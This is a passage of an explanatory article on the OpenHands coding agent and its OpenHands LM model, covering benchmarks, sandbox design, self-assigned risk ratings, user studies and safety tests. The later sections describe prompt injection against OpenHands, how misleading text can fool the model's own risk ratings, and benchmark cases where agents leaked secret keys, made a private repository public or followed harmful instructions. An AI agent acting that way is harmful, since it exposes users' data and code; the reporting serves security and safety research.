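The last of these undercuts one of the model's main selling points, that it could run on a single Nvidia 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The model's 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each and 32 GB at 8 bits, both too much for the card. At 4 bits they take up 16 GB and fit, but this kind of compression hurts the model's performance. The remaining 8 GB has to hold the model's working memory of the session, which grows with every token, so the full context window of 128,000 tokens probably wouldn't fit. Wang reports no score for a 4-bit version, so someone running OpenHands LM on a 3090 had no assurance of getting the performance in the announcement.

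The warning about other kinds of work proved correct. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 359 methods (functions belonging to a class) from Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in Verified. If training had made the model better at programming in general, it should have improved on other tasks in the same code. They also tested the model on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

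| Task | Base model | OpenHands LM |
|---|---|---|
| Write a method from its description | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Finish a half-written method | 60.2% | 48.8% |
| Repair a broken method | 47.4% | 13.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 25.8% |

The drop in repair is striking for a model trained to fix bugs. Formatting may explain part of it. The test gave the model no scaffold and asked for a single reply in a set format, and OpenHands LM didn't always follow that format. Across the seven fine-tuned models in the study, 47% of the new failures came from output that the test software couldn't parse, and the rest were real coding mistakes. Three other models made from the same base for the same purpose lost only 6 to 7 points on repair, so training on issue-fixing trajectories doesn't have to cause such a large drop. It is unclear why OpenHands LM lost more.

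### Later models

Wang promised a smaller model and further releases to address the weaknesses, but there seems to have been no v0.2. OpenHands did publish a version with 7 billion parameters and also has one with 1.5 billion, but both are labelled v0.1, like the original. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, lists only the 32-billion-parameter v0.1 under the company's name.

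The nearest thing to a successor to OpenHands LM is Devstral, which All Hands AI made with the French company Mistral AI in 2025. It is a 24-billion-parameter model built on a different base, Mistral Small 3, but its training began in much the same way, with OpenHands trajectories from SWE-Gym. The developers trained it first on a large, loosely filtered set and then on the trajectories that passed their strictest filters. They then used reinforcement learning on new attempts generated by the model, a step missing from OpenHands LM's training.

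Devstral scored 46.8% on Verified, nearly 10 points more than OpenHands LM under the same protocol. It is also easier to run at home, since its parameters need only 12 GB at 4 bits. In *Devstral*, Wang and Neubig recommended a single RTX 4090 or a Mac with 32 GB of memory. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Devstral, powerful new open source SWE agent model* reported that the two companies were already working on a larger follow-up.

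Small open models have kept improving. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) also used Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenHands, and its 32-billion-parameter model reached 62.2%, 25 points above OpenHands LM. The base model was therefore capable of much more than the company had achieved with it. The table also includes Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Its score comes from OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap*, which cites an independent test by Vals AI.

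| Model | Year | Parameters | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM | 2025 | 32 billion | OpenHands | 37.2% (up to 3 attempts) |
| Devstral Small | 2025 | 24 billion | OpenHands | 46.8% (up to 3 attempts) |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 2025 | 32 billion | R2E-Gym | 42.2%; 59.0% with the best of 16 attempts |
| SERA-32B | 2026 | 32 billion | SWE-agent | 49.5%; 54.2% with a longer context |
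| SWE-HERO-32B | 2026 | 32 billion | OpenHands | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | mini-SWE-agent | 93.4% |

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were close to the best closed ones. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Even at 4 bits each, these would take up 1,400 GB, or 59 of the cards Wang had in mind for OpenHands LM. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, the model's predecessor, which is the same size. OpenHands LM was meant to be both competitive and small enough for a home computer, but in late 2026 people still had to choose between a competitive model and one that small.

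The company now emphasises that its agent works with anyone's model. OpenHands' *MiniMax M2.5* (February 2026) called the platform and that open-weight model together "a fully open stack". Shen and colleagues' stricter standard for a fully open model also requires public training data and code.

### OpenHands as a research tool

In late 2026, OpenHands LM matters less than the practice behind it, in which researchers outside the company use OpenHands as a ready-made tool. Some build benchmarks with it. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a small software company and gives agents 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management and financial analysis. The agent works with real programs, including GitLab for code and RocketChat for messages, and language models play its colleagues. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes how a script checks several points in each task and gives partial credit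 for unfinished work.

Such tasks require an agent that can browse, run code and send messages, and OpenHands already combined these abilities. The results were mixed, and *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) concluded that agents were still far from handling office work reliably. Both later projects built their benchmarks on TheAgentCompany's environment.

Other researchers use OpenHands to produce or test training data. The SWE-HERO team trained its models on 300,000 trajectories in which the agent never ran code, then on 13,000 in which it did. Trajectories without code execution are much easier to collect because they don't require a working environment for each task. Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, generated all the trajectories, and the team released them all.

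By 2026 the recipe behind OpenHands LM had become a routine first step in training. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) used it to prepare two base models for a new training method. The tasks for this preparation came from SWE-Gym, and the teacher was Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. The preparation alone brought Qwen2.5-72B to 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified and GLM-4.5-Air to 35.2%.

A shared scaffold makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists OpenHands scores of 23.2% for Qwen3-32B and 52.6% for SWE-Lego-32B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Since the scaffold and base model are the same, most of the 29-point gain probably comes from the fine-tuning. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a similar approach to compare agent designs. It turns the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into conversations with a simulated user, and gives the same tools to standard OpenHands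 and two agents designed for dialogue.

However, a result obtained in one scaffold may not hold in another. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that agents averaged between 14 and 46 tool calls per task in OpenHands, depending on the model, and between 31 and 50 in SWE-agent. Fine-tuning can make a model more dependent on its scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for SWE-agent, on writing Django methods. Inside SWE-agent, with a limit of ten steps, it succeeded 39.6% of the time and its base model 8.6%. Without the scaffold, the fine-tuned model scored 66.6% and the base model 64.1%, so most of what the fine-tuned model had learned was how to work in SWE-agent.

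Scores also depend on settings such as the size of the context window. Shen and colleagues list Devstral Small 2, a later model in the Devstral line, at 50.0% on Verified with a 32,000-token window and 68.0% with a 256,000-token window. That 18-point gap is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new training methods.

OpenHands changes constantly, and V1 replaced much of the code that these experiments used. Rozière and colleagues recorded the exact OpenHands commit they used for their Devstral scores, so others can rerun the same software. For the July 2025 update of Devstral, they trained the model on a variety of imitation scaffolds and two formats for tool requests to make it less dependent on OpenHands.

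## Sandboxing and real use: production logs, user studies and security tests

In benchmark and training runs, agents work on throwaway copies of code, so a bad command does little harm. People who use OpenHands at work give the agent their own files, and often passwords and internet access. The platform limits the possible damage with a sandbox and checks on individual actions. Evidence on how OpenHands behaves in use comes from server logs, ratings by live users, and tests that give agents a chance to do something unsafe.

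### The original sandbox

V0 ran the agent's actions inside a Docker container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues describes the process:

1. The user chooses a Docker image (a template for containers), for example one with the right version of Python.
2. OpenHands builds a new image by adding its own server program to the user's.
3. At the start of a session, OpenHands starts a container from the new image and gives it access to one folder on the user's computer.
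4. For each action, OpenHands sends a request to the server inside the container, which carries it out.
5. The server sends back the result, which becomes the next observation.

In the discount example from the first section, the command to print `pricing.py` would run in the container and return the file's text. The agent's loop, including the calls to the model, ran outside the container.

The container protects the rest of the computer from the agent. An agent that tried to delete every file on the system would break only its own environment (Brennan, 2025, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*). The container does not protect the shared folder, because the agent needs to be able to change the user's files there.

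A container also does little to protect secrets. As Brennan acknowledges, the container may hold passwords, and an agent with internet access could send the company's source code elsewhere. Many agents use outside tools through MCP. If one of those tools can delete records from a company database, the container won't stop the agent from deleting them.

### Why V1 made isolation optional

Because the agent and the sandbox ran in separate processes, either one could crash while the other kept running, which corrupted the session. On shared servers, one user's agent could visit so many web pages that the oversized screenshots used up the container's resources and crashed other users' agents.

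The sandbox also made local tools harder to support. MCP is built on the assumption that a tool can run on the user's machine, with direct access to files, credentials and the code editor. To allow this in V0, the developers wrote second versions of some tools that bypassed the sandbox, and then had to maintain both versions. OpenHands eventually offered V0 users a mode without Docker, but V0 was still designed around a container.

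V1 runs the agent and its tools in a single process, by default on the user's own machine. In the SDK paper, Wang and colleagues describe optional isolation as a compromise between requiring containers, as V0 did, and doing without them. A developer can move an agent into a Docker container or onto a remote machine by changing a few lines of code. The agent's loop and tools then both run there, and a server in the container sends the events back to the user's program.

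This flexibility preserves safety only for people who turn isolation on, although Wang and colleagues say it comes "without sacrificing safety". OpenHands warns that without isolation, the agent can read and change any file that the user's account can, and run commands on the host. *Overview*, the company's guide to the V1 sandboxes, calls this mode "unsafe, but fast" and recommends Docker. The SDK therefore defaults to the less safe option. V0's rule protected even users who had never thought about security, though it also led the developers to build ways around it. Running without isolation seems reasonable for a programmer who watches the agent work on a small, backed-up project, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that works unattended or reads text written by strangers.

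### Risk ratings, confirmation and masked secrets

V1 adds checks on individual actions, which matter most when there is no container. In the standard setup, every tool that can change something has an extra field called `security_risk`, and the model must fill it in when it requests an action. OpenHands' *Security* gives four ratings:

- Low: reading files, listing folders and searching.
- Medium: editing or creating files, and calling web services.
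- High: deleting files, running system commands and gaining extra privileges.
- Unknown: anything the model has not rated or cannot judge.

A confirmation policy then determines whether the agent has to ask the user for approval. By default, it pauses before actions rated high or unknown risk. In the discount example, the agent would print the file (low) and edit it (medium) without asking, but wait for approval before deleting it. If the user says no, the agent can try something safer. Developers can lower the threshold, require approval for everything, or turn approval off. Brennan considers asking about nearly every action a "stopgap solution", because it removes much of the benefit of an autonomous agent and adds little security.

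The weakness of this system is that the model rates its own actions. A text that misleads it into choosing a harmful action may also mislead it into rating that action as low risk. Wang and colleagues admit that adversarial prompts can fool the ratings, that models classify actions inconsistently, and that the framework "cannot guarantee complete safety". (OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* refers at one point to a separate model for the ratings, but the company's more detailed descriptions have the acting model supply them.)

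OpenHands has since added analysers that use fixed rules to recognise known kinds of dangerous command. Developers can combine these with the model's own risk rating, and the software then uses the highest rating. A rating doesn't stop a command by itself, so developers must also set a confirmation policy that makes the agent ask before running high-risk commands. A misleading web page can't change the fixed rules, but they only catch dangers that the people who wrote them anticipated, and OpenHands says they do not replace a sandbox.

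When a bash command refers to a stored secret, such as a password or access key, OpenHands supplies the real value only as the command runs. If the value appears in the output, OpenHands replaces it with a placeholder. This helps keep secrets out of the event log and the model's input. The command still receives the real value, which it needs to log in, so masking protects more against accidental exposure than against a harmful command.

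Brennan thinks limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a list of websites the sandbox is allowed to contact, give stronger protection. Large organisations often already have the tools for this, but small startups usually don't, and setting up such limits takes time.

### Errors in production

For 15 days, the company ran V0 and V1 side by side for its users. Wang and colleagues went through the logs of failed conversations and counted the errors that came from OpenHands itself.

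| Errors per 1,000 conversations | V0 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| SDK | not applicable | 29.7 |
| Reported total | 78.0 | 30.0 |

The total error rate fell by 61% from V0 to V1. The most common V0 error, at 43.0 per 1,000 conversations, was a failed login between the program that managed conversations and the sandbox. Another 18.8 per 1,000 occurred because the sandbox wasn't ready in time. V1 removes the connection between these two parts, so such errors can't occur, and the redesign is probably why they disappeared. V1 can still isolate the agent by running all of it in a container.

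The overall reduction is less certain. Wang and colleagues do not report assigning users at random, so the two groups may have had different kinds of work. They also don't give the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The subtotals fall short of the totals by 8.2 errors per 1,000 in V0 and 0.3 in V1.

The count excludes errors from model providers, such as refusing requests that arrive too quickly. That makes sense when comparing two designs, but users would have experienced these failures too. It is also hard to separate provider errors from OpenHands' own. Most of V1's remaining errors came from a bug in the condenser, which summarises old events, and the bug appeared after a model provider put new restrictions on messages. OpenHands has fixed it, so V1's error rate may have fallen further. None of these figures measure how good the agent's work was in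 the conversations that ran without errors.

### What live users preferred

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users of a web version of OpenHands. Six of the ten authors did the work while at OpenHands. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars each time it stopped working. The software randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent, which makes the comparisons fairer than the one between V0 and V1.

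Only about 5% of sessions received a rating (1,747 in all, with an average of 4.07). To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features, including the user's tone, the number of messages, and whether the agent had pushed code to a shared repository. For each version of the agent, they then calculated:

estimated rating = *R* + λ(*P*ᵤ − *P*ᵣ)

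*R* is the average real rating, *P*ᵤ the average prediction for unrated sessions, *P*ᵣ the average prediction for rated sessions, and λ the weight given to the predictions. If the real ratings average 4.1, the predictions average 3.8 for unrated sessions and 4.0 for rated ones, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0. The correction allows for the possibility that people who gave no rating were less satisfied.

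They tested two changes of model and two changes to the scaffold. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on satisfaction, real ratings only | Effect with predictions added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
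| Different threshold for summarising history | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The result for GPT-5 is the most solid, because it is clear from the real ratings alone. The first and third results depend on the predictions, which may have helped less than reported. If predictions correlate with real ratings at *r*, this method can at best shrink the interval to √(1 − *r*²) of its original width. The best model reached a correlation of 0.29 on ratings held back from its training, which allows a reduction of about 4%. Chen and colleagues report an average reduction of nearly 40%. A possible explanation is that they trained the final model on the same ratings they used in the comparisons, which would make the intervals too narrow.

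This also weakens their conclusion that the choice of model matters more to users than the scaffold. On real ratings alone, showing the plan had a larger effect than upgrading from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. The summarising test compared thresholds of 80 and 120 steps. Chen and colleagues concluded that the lower threshold saves money without making users less satisfied, but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable difference in satisfaction.

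With GPT-5, users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session and the agent pushed code in 45% of sessions, compared with 19.2 messages and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that users were giving up earlier, which fits GPT-5's lower ratings better than the alternative explanation that the agent needed less help. They also recorded misunderstandings in fewer GPT-5 sessions (18%, against 28%), but they identified these from users' messages, and people who leave early write fewer complaints.

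GPT-5's low ratings are surprising because it beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks in the study. Users preferred Claude for four of the seven matching kinds of work. Benchmark scores and user ratings differed most for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users. Some kinds of work had as few as 35 ratings, so the individual results are rough.

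Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark and user results for these two models as negatively correlated, at −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers in their table give a correlation of about +0.30. With only seven pairs, none of these values is reliably different from zero. The data do support the more limited claim that a model can score higher on benchmarks and still satisfy users less.

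### Tests for unsafe actions

Users may be satisfied with an agent that has done something dangerous, so Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, tested what agents running on OpenHands do when a task gives them an opportunity to cause harm. They wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to produce variations, for a total of 356. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, including data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss. The agent works in a container with local copies of office programs, and language models play colleagues and customers. In some tasks the user or a colleague has bad intentions, and in others nobody does but the easiest solution is unsafe.

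Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a script to check for actual damage, such as a deleted file or a published secret, and used GPT-4.1 to find unsafe attempts that failed in the trajectory. Both percentages of unsafe behaviour are based only on tasks in which the agent reached the risky part.

| Model | Unsafe, according to GPT-4.1 | Unsafe, according to the script | Never reached the risky part |
|---|---|---|---|
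| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

GPT-4.1 rated Claude Sonnet 4's behavior as unsafe in about 30% of all 356 tasks and o3-mini's in about 41%. It rated Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 as relatively safe, but the script found damage more often with them than with any other model. This is probably because they are more capable and so finish more of what they start, including the harmful parts.

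Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted unsafely in 85.7% of the tasks where nobody meant any harm, compared with 30% of those with a malicious user. When asked for ordinary help with some code, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into it. Several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. A container can't prevent either mistake, because the agent had legitimate access to everything it used.

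The true rates of unsafe behavior may be higher. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's trajectories and judged 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labeled 36% unsafe. Every task contains a trap, though, so the percentages don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary work.

*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark also run with OpenHands' CodeAct agent, found that unsafe behaviour was common with several newer models too. The agent was given 275 professional tasks with a harmful instruction, such as writing a legal memo that plays down a client's violations. It complied with the harmful part in 22.3% of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate fell from 47.3% with GPT-5 to 32.8% with GPT-5.2, but was above 60% with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such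 benchmarks, reports that prompts telling the agent to be careful reduced unsafe behaviour in SafePro by only 5–10%.

An agent may also behave safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which used a different scaffold, gave each model five attempts at each of 110 harmless-sounding requests with risky consequences. Every model except GPT-6 Astra, which did best, acted unsafely at least once in five attempts on most of the tasks. If attempts are independent, a 13% chance of unsafe behavior on each one is enough to give about a 50% chance of at least one unsafe result in five (1 − 0.87⁵).

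These studies show that the models OpenHands runs can act unsafely. None of them compares OpenHands with another scaffold on the same tasks, so they don't show whether OpenHands makes unsafe actions more or less likely than other scaffolds do.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

An outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported in March 2025 that OpenHands was open to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, file or issue for an instruction. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* (2025), the company acknowledged the report that month but did not answer later inquiries, and Rehberger made it public in August. In the post published four days later, Brennan called prompt injection a serious problem, described the defences above, and said the company had seen demonstrations but no real-world attack. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025)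 lists nine other products in which Rehberger reported similar weaknesses that August, many of them unfixed at the time.

Two ordinary software flaws became public in 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33718* describes one that let logged-in users run commands in the agent's sandbox without going through the agent. The harm was limited because these users could already ask the agent to run commands there. Version 1.5.0 fixed the flaw. The second flaw affected versions up to 0.62.0, from the V0 period. *CVE-2026-19022* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it medium severity and notes that OpenHands deleted the original report from GitHub. Version 1.7.0 seems to have removed the affected file.
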